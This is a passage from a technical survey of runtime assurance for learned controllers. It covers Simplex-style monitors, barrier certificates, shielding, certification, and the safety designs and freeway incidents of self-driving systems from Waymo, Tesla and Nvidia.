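In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to a microgrid, a small network of power sources and users that can run with or without the main grid. The microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the inverter, the device that converts the solar panels' output to alternating current. To be safe, this voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts (465.6 to 494.4 volts). The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency as the demand for power changes.

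A microgrid has no simple equivalent of a braking distance, because its voltages, currents and frequencies all affect one another. Damare and colleagues used a barrier certificate instead. This is a function *h* of the system's state that meets two conditions:

- *h* is negative in every unsafe state.
- Under the fallback, d*h*/d*t* + *σ*(*h*) ≥ 0, where *σ* is an increasing function that equals 0 when *h* is 0.

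The second condition lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. So if *h* is positive when the fallback takes over, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

An invented example with one variable shows how the certificate produces a switching rule. Let *x* be the percentage by which the voltage differs from its target, which must stay between −3 and 3. The fallback reduces the error according to d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. The function *h* = 9 − *x*² is then a barrier certificate, because it is negative outside the limits and never decreases under the fallback, where its rate of change is 2*x*².

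Suppose the neural network proposes a command that would raise *x* by 4 percentage points per second for the next 0.1 s. The monitor predicts *h* from its present value and rate of change, which gives 9 − *x*² − 0.8*x*. This prediction ignores the curvature of *h*, which can cause an error of up to 0.16, so the monitor subtracts 0.16 and switches if the result is zero or less.

| Voltage error now | *h* now | Predicted *h* | Prediction minus 0.16 | Decision |
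|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 5.00 | 3.40 | 3.24 | Allow the command |
| 2.5% | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 | Allow the command |
| 2.6% | 2.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 | Switch to the fallback |
| 2.7% | 1.71 | −0.45 | −0.61 | Switch to the fallback |

The rule switches at 2.6% because one more step would take the voltage exactly to its limit.

The microgrid's monitor works the same way but uses longer formulas. It predicts *h* with a Taylor expansion, which uses how fast *h* is changing, how fast that rate is itself changing, and so on. The bound on the prediction error holds only within a chosen range of states, so the monitor also switches if one step could take the system outside that range.

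Damare and colleagues found the certificates by starting with a Lyapunov function for the droop controller and using an optimization program to expand the region it covered. The resulting polynomials had between 41 and 92 terms. Engineers do this work in advance, so during operation the monitor only has to evaluate formulas. Earlier methods computed the set of states the system could reach at every step, which takes far more computing.

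The 2022 proof has a small gap. The monitor predicts *h* at the end of each step, but the proof treats this prediction as a lower limit for the entire step. That would be wrong if *h* dipped below zero and recovered before the step ended. Each step lasts only 3.2 milliseconds, so this is unlikely, but a complete proof would have to rule it out.

### Results with and without attacks

Training the neural network by reinforcement learning took a million simulated steps and about two hours. The network received 100 points when the voltage was within 1 volt of the target, and otherwise lost points according to the square of the error. It lost 1,000 points for outputting an action that would make the monitor switch.

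Damare and colleagues then tested it on RTDS, a simulator that the power industry uses to model electrical networks in real time. In each of three arrangements, they ran the neural network and the droop controller separately, starting both from the same 100 states.

| Power sources | Time to reach target: neural network | Droop controller | Average error afterwards: neural network | Droop controller |
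|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| Solar panels and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Solar panels, diesel and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The network was about 30% faster, held the voltage more steadily, and never triggered the switching rule in these runs. But when the researchers used the network trained for the first arrangement in the second, its average error was 4.7 times as large as before, or about 0.5 volts. This was no better than the droop controller's error.

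One test checked whether the monitor switched too early by replacing the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor took over after 127.4 steps, only about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded its limit at 130.2 steps.

The attack program searched for states close to ordinary ones in which the network would give a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states for each of the three arrangements, it found eight, six and five such states, few enough that ordinary testing could easily have missed them. The network broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases when it ran alone, and in none of them with the monitor in place.

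These tests did not cover attacks that send false readings to the monitor. The property also covers only the solar inverter's voltage, so the monitor would not step in if the neural network caused trouble elsewhere in the microgrid.

The proof treats the equations as an exact description of the microgrid. The researchers compared their equations with RTDS and found that the voltages differed by at most 0.21%. A later version of the study, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, renames the design Bb-Simplex and extends it to models with a known maximum error and to systems that switch between modes, such as a battery that can charge or discharge.

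### Retraining the network after a switch

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control after a switch until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, used this time to correct the network:

1. When the monitor rejects a command, the system adds that command to the training data with a large penalty.
2. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands that nobody carries out. A simulator predicts what each would have done, and reinforcement learning updates the network.
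3. The monitor returns control when another switch is unlikely to follow soon.

One test system was a simulated rover that drove towards a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it needed 0.2 m to stop, and it had to stay 0.2 m from obstacles, plus a centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensors. At that speed, the fallback controller therefore took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which kept the two controllers from repeatedly switching.

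The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network at several stages, without its monitor and from the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Result, of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
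| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on the situations the rover met. The network did not improve steadily. After 20,000 updates, it was safer but ran out of time more often and earned a slightly lower average reward. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so these figures do not measure how well the corrections would work in a new field.

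The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only turn off the pump, because no controller can remove insulin already in the body. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it no longer did so in any run.

Damare and colleagues retrained their microgrid network in a similar way. Afterwards, none of the 19 attacks worked when the fallback had kept control long enough for sufficient retraining, but some still worked with the shortest of the three settings for returning control. The researchers did not search for new attacks on the retrained networks, so the networks may have learned little beyond these cases.

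The monitor's guarantee still holds after this retraining because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. But the monitor can affect what the network learns. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. In one version, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned only from the replacement. When tested without the monitor, these networks made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs. In the other version, the training data included the unrecoverable action with a penalty, and the networks made no such moves. Correcting mistakes without including them in the training data can therefore keep the network from learning to avoid them, and engineers could easily overlook this effect.

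### Other ways to limit a learner

Simplex limits learning by deciding which controller runs the system, whereas Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov design limits the actions the learner can choose. Engineers find a Lyapunov function for the task and offer the learner only actions that reduce it. Any sequence of choices then brings the system closer to its goal, much as Gordon's proof covered every choice the lander's plan permitted.

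Shielding checks each action separately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines a shield as a part that rejects or replaces an unsafe command. If the car's learned controller output a command to accelerate too close to the obstacle, a shield might substitute a gentler command and keep the learned controller active, whereas Simplex would switch to the brakes. The same survey uses "safety filter" for a part that changes a command as little as possible to meet a safety condition.

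Constrained reinforcement learning limits the learner's unsafe behaviour on average. For instance, engineers might allow an average of at most one collision in 1,000 runs, but a controller that meets this limit can still crash on its next run. Phan and colleagues note that one well-known method, Constrained Policy Optimization, satisfies its constraints only approximately, though it does limit how severe the violations can be.

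| Method | What it limits | Guarantee during training | Guarantee in use | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov design | The choices offered | Every permitted choice reduces the Lyapunov function | The same, if the choices stay restricted | A suitable Lyapunov function |
| Shielding | Each action | No forbidden action reaches the system while the shield is on | The same, if the shield stays on | A model of which actions are safe, often with a finite list of states |
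| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average cost | Approximate limits on the average | No guarantee for a single run | A cost that captures the harm |
| Simplex | Who has control | The system stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state | The same, if the monitor and fallback stay in place | A trusted fallback and switching rule |

The guarantees for Lyapunov design, shielding and Simplex also depend on an accurate model of the system. Lyapunov design probably protects the learner best from its own mistakes, because the learner never has a bad option to choose. But somebody has to understand the task well enough to list the options. Simplex requires less understanding of the task, because the fallback controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the task well.

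### A fallback that nobody has verified

Even a simple fallback can be hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by having the monitor check a complete escape plan at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds further commands that should bring the system to a permanently safe state.
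3. The monitor simulates the entire sequence. If every step is safe, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. For a car, the plan might be to steer to the roadside and stop.

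Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used the ACAS Xu neural networks, which were designed to compare one pair of aircraft at a time. In a test with three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other with the networks alone. With the monitor, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone again failed, and the monitor kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft flew in a roundabout pattern that nobody had programmed.

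The monitor also interfered less when the danger was small. Four aircraft stayed 5,342 feet apart under the networks alone but took long detours. With the monitor, they flew more directly and came within 1,600 feet of each other, which was still above the minimum allowed distance.

This approach needs far more computing during use. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. With two seconds between decisions, one laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The system stays safe when a check is slow, because the monitor falls back on its stored plan, but the aircraft may then spend much of their time avoiding one another and make little progress.

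### What can defeat the monitor

All these guarantees depend on an accurate model. If rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. A monitor that still takes over at 43.2 m will let it hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a spacecraft experiment whose guarantee relied on the equations of motion, limits on disturbances and thruster strength, and a verified fallback. It adds that a position sensor's uncertainty estimate does not provide this limit on disturbances.

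*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) instead describes a monitor that adjusts its safety margin during use. The monitor continually measures its prediction errors and allows an action only if the predicted level of safety exceeds a margin based on those errors. This helps when conditions change gradually, but a margin based on past errors can be too small when something new happens.

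The monitor also needs reliable sensors. If the car's distance reading is 4 m too high, the monitor takes over at a true distance of 39.2 m, which is too late. A monitor that relies on the same learned detector as the planner cannot brake for an obstacle that the detector misses. The microgrid avoided this problem because its monitor used measured voltages and currents, which don't need a learned model to interpret them.

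The fallback must also be able to reach a safe state in time. A car can do this by stopping, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* points out that a fallback needs more control over the system than the learned controller has, or it cannot undo what the learned controller did. Requiring a faster recovery can reduce the number of states from which the fallback can recover. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designed fallbacks for an inverted pendulum that would recover within 2 or 2.5 seconds. With a 1-second deadline, the fallbacks could recover from too few states to be useful.

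Engineers can allow for all these errors with a wider margin, but the monitor will then interrupt good behaviour more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to set the margin. A single margin calculated in advance takes little computing, but it has to be very cautious because it must suit every situation. Recalculating the margin during use allows more freedom but takes time. The paper combines them by doing most of the calculation beforehand and adding the current situation during use. This method kept a vehicle within 1 metre of its path with about one brief intervention per run. The extra calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average, but a guarantee has to be based on the worst case, which was 4.13 milliseconds.

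### Racing in the rain with a certified way out

A monitor is most useful when the learned controller pushes the system hard, but models are also least accurate then. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an accurate model only for the recovery controller. The method certifies a "tube" of states around a cautious path. From anywhere in the tube, the recovery controller brings the system back towards the path at a known rate.

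Let *L* be the distance from the path, *γ* the rate of recovery and *D* the largest effect of disturbances and model errors. After a switch at time 0,

*L*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*γt*) *L*(0) + (*D*/*γ*)(1 − e^(−*γt*))

The first term shrinks, and the second approaches *D*/*γ*, the distance that disturbances can maintain. The system stays inside a tube of radius *r* as long as *D* is no more than *γr*. Engineers can therefore calculate how much model error they can allow without losing the guarantee. In the team's simulated drone flights, *γ* was 0.14 per second, so without disturbances the bound on *L* halves about every five seconds.

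The drone had to fly past an obstacle whose exact size it did not know. Its fast plan assumed an obstacle much smaller than the real one, and its recovery plan allowed for the largest possible. The drone reached its goal safely in all 20 trials and took 5.2 seconds on average. A filter that blended commands from the same two plans was also safe every time but took 6.7 seconds. The certificate let the drone stray at most 8 cm from the cautious path before switching, so most of the time saved probably came from following a single plan after the switch.

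With another filter, the drone crashed in all 20 trials, but the researchers had given that filter the wrong obstacle size. The crashes show the danger of a bad model and are little evidence about filters in general. Some gusts were also stronger than the limit up to which the proof guarantees recovery, so the evidence that the drone can handle them is only experimental.

The team then tested a full-size racing car in the rain at up to 20 m/s. One planner followed an aggressive line and another a cautious one, and both predicted the car's path five seconds ahead. In one corner, the monitor predicted that the car would cross its threshold in 1.68 seconds and scheduled a switch to the cautious planner 0.75 seconds ahead. Over 30 minutes it made eight such recoveries. The error measure combined the car's sideways distance from the cautious line with how fast that distance was changing. Its median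 fell from 0.38 before the switch to 0.04 afterwards.

The demonstration on real hardware was demanding, but it did not test the edge of the tube. In the recovery the researchers describe in detail, the car was less than half a metre from its cautious line, although the tube allowed up to 1.41 m when the car was not drifting further away. The proof also covers only a single switch to the cautious planner. The car evidently returned to its aggressive line between recoveries, but Berrueta and colleagues leave a guarantee for that return to future work.

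### Interrupting a controller before it has adapted

A monitor can also intervene too soon. Suppose a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's thrusters. An adaptive controller will at first push the wrong way, then detect the fault and correct its commands. If the monitor takes over permanently at the first large error, the controller has no time to adapt.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated spacecraft. The adaptive controller recovered from 97.8% of reversed controls when the faults were within its training range, while a conventional controller that could not detect faults recovered from none. But a monitor that stayed in its safe mode once triggered could still suppress the adaptive controller.

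Shojaei's solution was to give the controller a deadline to adapt and recover. If the controller misses it, the monitor takes over. Engineers set the deadline using split conformal prediction, a statistical method, applied to past recovery times. With 99 recorded times, for example, they could set the deadline at the 95th shortest. A new recovery that resembles the recorded ones then has at least a 95% chance of finishing in time. With this deadline, the adaptive controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the monitor still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

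A deadline of this kind limits how often the monitor interrupts a controller that would have succeeded, but not the damage done during the wait, so engineers still need to know that the fallback can rescue the system when the deadline expires. A slowly turning spacecraft can often wait, but the car in the earlier example cannot wait at 43.2 m. The statistics also depend on new faults resembling old ones. For faults beyond its original training range, a retrained version of the controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases.

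### Certification

Aviation regulators normally approve software by checking that it correctly carries out a fixed design. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby gives two reasons why adaptive controllers do not fit this process. Engineers cannot verify stability against a model that the controller learns during flight, and the software is not a fixed algorithm that always responds the same way. Rushby suggests that advanced control theory might overcome the first problem.

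Simplex avoids much of this difficulty because the monitor and fallback can be fixed, conventional programs, which engineers can certify without assuming anything about how the learned controller will behave. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of software agents for engineering and operations, reports that the approach has spread to flight control and spacecraft. In that system, learned agents make proposals, established programs such as equation solvers act as the verified level, and a rules engine decides between them.

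However, Rushby argues that any controller for damaged aircraft rests on assumptions about the damage. Certification is in principle a standard problem for damage that fits those assumptions, but for other damage engineers can offer only simulations, which are weak evidence. He thinks useful assumptions are almost impossible to state, because any part of a wing or tail might break off, or stay attached and flap. A Simplex monitor has the same problem, since damage also changes which situations its fallback controller can recover from.

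Duplicate computers do not protect against mistakes in the monitor's code. *GURU* reports that the main concern about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. This is a good reason for Simplex to keep the monitor and fallback separate from the learned controller's code and sensors.

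Rules for learned components in aircraft are still developing. European and American regulators have issued guidance, and the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard. *GURU* describes this work as placing learned components in a development process that includes independent verification.

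## Self-driving cars that combine learned and hand-written parts

Cars that depend on learned components already carry paying passengers, while aviation regulators are still working out how to approve such components. A traditional driving system has perception, planning and control modules like the parcel robot's, plus one for prediction. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to list nearby objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, so the planner can keep the car clear of them.

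### Learned models and hand-written rules in Apollo

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, examined the code of Apollo 5.0, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They found 28 learned models among 621,324 lines of code, all of them in perception and prediction. Recognizing a traffic light took five steps:

1. The software looked up the light's expected position on a detailed map.
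2. A learned model drew boxes around the lights in that part of the camera image. Hand-written code removed impossible boxes, such as those with a negative area, and boxes that overlapped others by 60% or more.
3. One of three further models, depending on the shape of the light, estimated the probability of each colour.
4. If no probability was above 0.5, the code reported the colour as unknown.
5. A hand-written tracker compared the result with earlier ones. It filled in a missing colour from a moment before and rejected changes that should not happen, such as yellow to green.

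The rules made up for some of the models' mistakes, but they also depended on how the models behaved. If a retrained model gave the right colour a probability of only 0.45, the code would report an unknown light, much as the parcel robot stopped braking for obstacles that its new detector scored below 0.8. Apollo's other default confidence thresholds included 0.95 for a lane line, 0.4 for an obstacle in a camera image, and 0.1 for a cluster of lidar points.

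The models also affected one another indirectly. The lane detector's output helped calibrate the camera, and the software used that calibration to adjust the camera's obstacle detections. A new lane detector could therefore change where the car estimated a pedestrian to be, an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

Apollo's automated tests ran only 21.5% of its lines of code and 13.3% of its branches, the alternative routes a program can take at each decision. Peng and colleagues thought this understandable, since Apollo was still under development and much of the testing effort went into the models. But testing a model by itself would not reveal mismatches between it and the surrounding rules.

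These figures are out of date. *Moving Forward* (2024) describes a later release, Apollo 9.0, which had newer camera and lidar detectors but kept the modular structure and still listed the same two types of lane model.

### From a small perception error to hard braking

An error can grow as it passes between modules. In an invented example, a van is parked 1 metre outside the car's lane. The detector places it correctly in one camera image but 0.3 metres too close to the lane in the next, a tenth of a second later. The prediction module divides this 0.3-metre shift by the time between images and calculates that the van is moving sideways at 3 metres per second. At that speed the van would enter the lane in about a quarter of a second, so the planner brakes hard, and the driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

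A test that accepts any position within half a metre would count both detections as correct. A new detector could have a smaller average error than the old one, and so a better score, but its position estimates could jump more from image to image, making the car brake for parked vans more often. Apollo's trackers reduced such jumps by combining each new measurement with a forecast from earlier ones. However, heavy smoothing makes the car slower to detect that a van really is pulling out.

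Perception scores can also mislead because they usually count errors without regard to their consequences. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle may lower the score as much as missing a cyclist in front. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by how hard the car would have to maneuver to avoid the resulting collision.

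Engineers also need a way to tell which module caused a failure. *MoDitector* (2025) checks the planner's path only against the objects that earlier modules reported to it, and counts the planner as at fault if the path runs into one of them. By this test, the planner that braked for the van was not at fault.

### What happens when engineers improve the detector

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measured how often a better detector leads to better decisions. In ten comparisons, the researchers replaced one detector with another that used more computation and looked at the moments when this changed the car's braking. The braking got worse in 37% to 52% of those moments. When the researchers estimated distances from a single camera, this proportion depended little on how good the detectors were.

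Another test used 12,146 short scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. A rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, received the output of a detector that used either 320-pixel or 640-pixel images. For comparison, an end-to-end planner, a single learned system that goes from camera images to a path, received images at either half or full resolution.

| Effect of sharper images | Detector with rule-based planner | End-to-end planner |
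|---|---|---|
| Scenes affected | 1,004 | 7,596 |
| Of those, scenes with a worse overall score | 62.1% | 42.1% |
| Scenes in which the score for at-fault collisions changed | 110 | 89 |
| Of those, scenes with a worse collision score | 42.7% | 55.1% |

With the rule-based planner, sharper images made the overall score worse in most of the scenes they affected. Nearly all of these scenes involved a change in how far the car got, but few involved a collision. The end-to-end planner has no boundary between perception and planning, but it still did worse in two-fifths of the scenes affected. The collision results are too uncertain to show whether sharper images did more good or harm with either planner.

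Better perception can still help. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested R2R, a method for adapting published detectors to a particular vehicle. The simulated car chose a new path every half second, and a run succeeded if the car had no at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, broke no rules and did not stall. R2R raised PDM-Closed's success rate with all three detectors, mainly by reducing collisions. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, improved with two of the three.

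The researchers also gave both planners the true positions of all objects in the cameras' view. PDM-Closed then succeeded in 89.7% of runs and Diffusion Planner in only 56.8%, which means many of the failures had causes other than the detector. Diffusion Planner's results also call for caution because *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* found that random variation in this planner changed its decisions as often as a new detector did.

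Planners that learn from sensor data have a similar weakness. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), 71% to 85% of their collisions involved an object they had detected, and only 11% to 21% involved one they had missed.

Tests of the planner on recorded data have limits too, because the recording does not react to what the car does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems' scores on NAVSIM with their results in a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next. The two rankings agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90. For the part of the score that measures collisions, the correlation was only 0.45, which could be due to chance with only eight systems.

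### Tesla's single network

Tesla trains one neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defended this choice in an October 2025 post, quoted in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined, and that removing them lets training improve everything from the sensors to the driving commands together. He added that a single network runs in a predictable amount of time.

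He also argued that people cannot easily write down the values involved in driving. In his example, a car must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but the car has a clear view and nobody is coming. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for this choice, even though a person sees at once what to do.

The task is hard to learn. According to captaincaptain's notes on a talk by Elluswamy, the network must turn about 2 billion pieces of data, mostly the last 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, into two outputs, steering and acceleration. The notes list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges. None of the benefits in Elluswamy's post involves checking a command before the car carries it out, so the post doesn't explain how Tesla limits the harm from a bad command.

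### Waymo's learned driver and separate check

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also trains its driving models together. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The second, based on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

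These parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training, so corrections can pass through the whole system. The system also outputs objects and road features in a form that ordinary programs can use. This design is a compromise between Tesla's approach and the traditional one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes the same point in its title.

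A separate validation layer in the car then checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and describes it as both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop". Waymo describes no calculation like the one behind the microgrid monitor's switching rule.

Waymo does not explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path, such as whether it tries another, brakes or pulls over. The company calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description the decoder supplies both the paths and signals for validating them. The layer therefore seems to rely partly on the system it checks. If that system fails to detect a closed lane, the layer could miss it too.

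### Nvidia's two driving systems

Nvidia supplies Mercedes-Benz with software that runs two complete driving systems side by side. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the design in a January 2026 speech (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). One system, Alpamayo, learns to drive end to end. The other is a conventional system that took six or seven years to build, and engineers can trace its decisions. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when the evaluator rates the situation as safe with enough confidence, and otherwise gives control to the conventional system.

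This closely resembles the Simplex architecture, but Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, how early it must switch, or whether the conventional system can recover from every situation in which it might take over. A learned driver can be confident and wrong, so a rule based on confidence is weaker than one based on braking distance. In the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, the human driver is also a fallback. NVIDIA describes the car's system as Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it at all times.

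Sources differ on whether Alpamayo itself runs in the car. Converge Digest reported that NVIDIA presented it as a large "teacher" model from which developers would produce smaller models for vehicles, while NVIDIA's product page describes Alpamayo itself as running in the end-to-end system. The conventional system probably also has learned parts, because NVIDIA's safety report describes modular driving software with more than 20 neural networks.

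| | Tesla | Waymo | Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What normally drives | One network | Learned models trained together | One end-to-end system |
| What can overrule it | Nothing mentioned in Elluswamy's reasons | A validation layer that uses AI | A conventional driving system |
| What remains unclear | How Tesla limits a bad command | What follows a rejected path | What exactly triggers the switch |

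### Waymo's safety record and the freeway order

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its cars' routes and conditions. But the difference is large and the mileage is substantial, so this is good evidence that the cars have been safer on average.

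The average covers many versions of the software, so it cannot show that the latest update is safe. It also provides little evidence about rare situations, and freeway rides, which began only in late 2025, probably account for a small part of the mileage.

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles, updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

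On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to operate on city streets.

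No public account establishes which component failed in November. In its recall filing, Waymo said the cars in the earlier incidents had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions only the failure to recognize closures, so its account is more definite than the filing's.

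The validation layer apparently did not keep the cars out of the closure either. It may have lacked information about the closed lanes, had no rule for them, or rejected a path too late. Each fault would need a different repair. Before it considers lifting the order, California wants evidence that the whole system can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The order is consistent with the crash figures. A car can crash far less often than human drivers and still repeat one dangerous mistake. If that mistake happens near road workers, it could kill several people before it had much effect on an average over 270 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even in the year of the two freeway suspensions.

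### Whether to remove the modules

The main argument for replacing the modules with a single network is that modules discard information. A perception module might report a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone. If its list of objects has no field for that detail, even a well-trained planner cannot use it. A single network can learn that such details matter, and engineers do not have to retune thresholds between modules.

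Waymo's design passes rich learned information between the parts and still produces a readable list of objects for the check, so engineers can train the parts together and still keep some intermediate results. Tesla could object that somebody still has to choose what goes on the list, and that a check based on it protects only against hazards its designers thought of. Waymo's cars have even entered closed freeway lanes, which are common enough that any designer would think of them.

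The argument for keeping the modules is that engineers can inspect what passes between them. A network trained to imitate drivers may learn the wrong reason for an action. In an example from qwagrox, it learns to brake when the brake lights ahead come on, although the human drivers were braking for a red light. In a modular system, engineers can check whether the car detected the red light. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, argues that regulators cannot dictate exactly how an end-to-end system will behave in every situation, and that nobody can guarantee that a fully neural system will never have a lapse of judgement. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models sometimes make things up, and that a car cannot start over when this happens.

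Elluswamy replies that engineers can probe Tesla's network for its reasoning and its understanding of three-dimensional space, according to a profile by CEO Interviews. Probing could help find faults, but it is weaker than a check on the network's commands. A probe can show that the network holds information about a red light without showing that the car braked because of that information. Probing after a drive also can't stop a bad command during the drive.

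A better reply is that modular systems are often less transparent than their diagrams suggest. In Apollo, a lane detector could alter where the car placed obstacles, and Waymo's recall filing left two explanations open. This mostly weakens the claim that modules make faults easy to diagnose, but it does not affect the argument for a separate check, because such a check needs only a proposed path and a reliable description of the road.

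Waymo's crash record cannot settle the dispute, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their sensors and maps. To isolate the effect of the modules, a company would have to train both designs on the same data, give them the same sensors and compare them on the same roads. No company appears to have published such a test.

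## Updating learned skills and language models inside fixed systems

Engineers can improve a modular robot by replacing one learned part at a time, but each replacement changes a machine that people already rely on. A retrained skill is also harder to review than ordinary software, because nobody can interpret the changes to its weights, and a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Two papers by largely the same researchers, which first appeared in April 2026, examine robots whose learned skills change while the planner stays fixed.

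### One update, step by step

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grasping skill updated from version 1.2 to 1.3. The new version grips with 40% more force and skips a check that the hand is aligned with the object. It works faster and succeeds more often. The force stays below the robot's hard limit, so a run-time monitor that checks one action at a time would allow every grasp. But the rate of anomalies, such as near-violations of the force limit, rises from 5% to 18%. The robot's recovery procedure also relied on the alignment check, so a failed grasp is now harder to recover from.

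Their procedure takes a new version through seven stages:

1. **Registration.** The system stores the new version beside the old one, with a record of its parent version, its inputs and outputs, its permissions and the other software it needs. The planner cannot use it yet.
2. **Compatibility checks.** The system compares the new version with the old one and with the robot's safety rules.
3. **Sandbox.** The new version performs standard tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and missing tools.
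4. **Shadow run.** The new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old one moves the robot. The new version's actions play out in a simulator.
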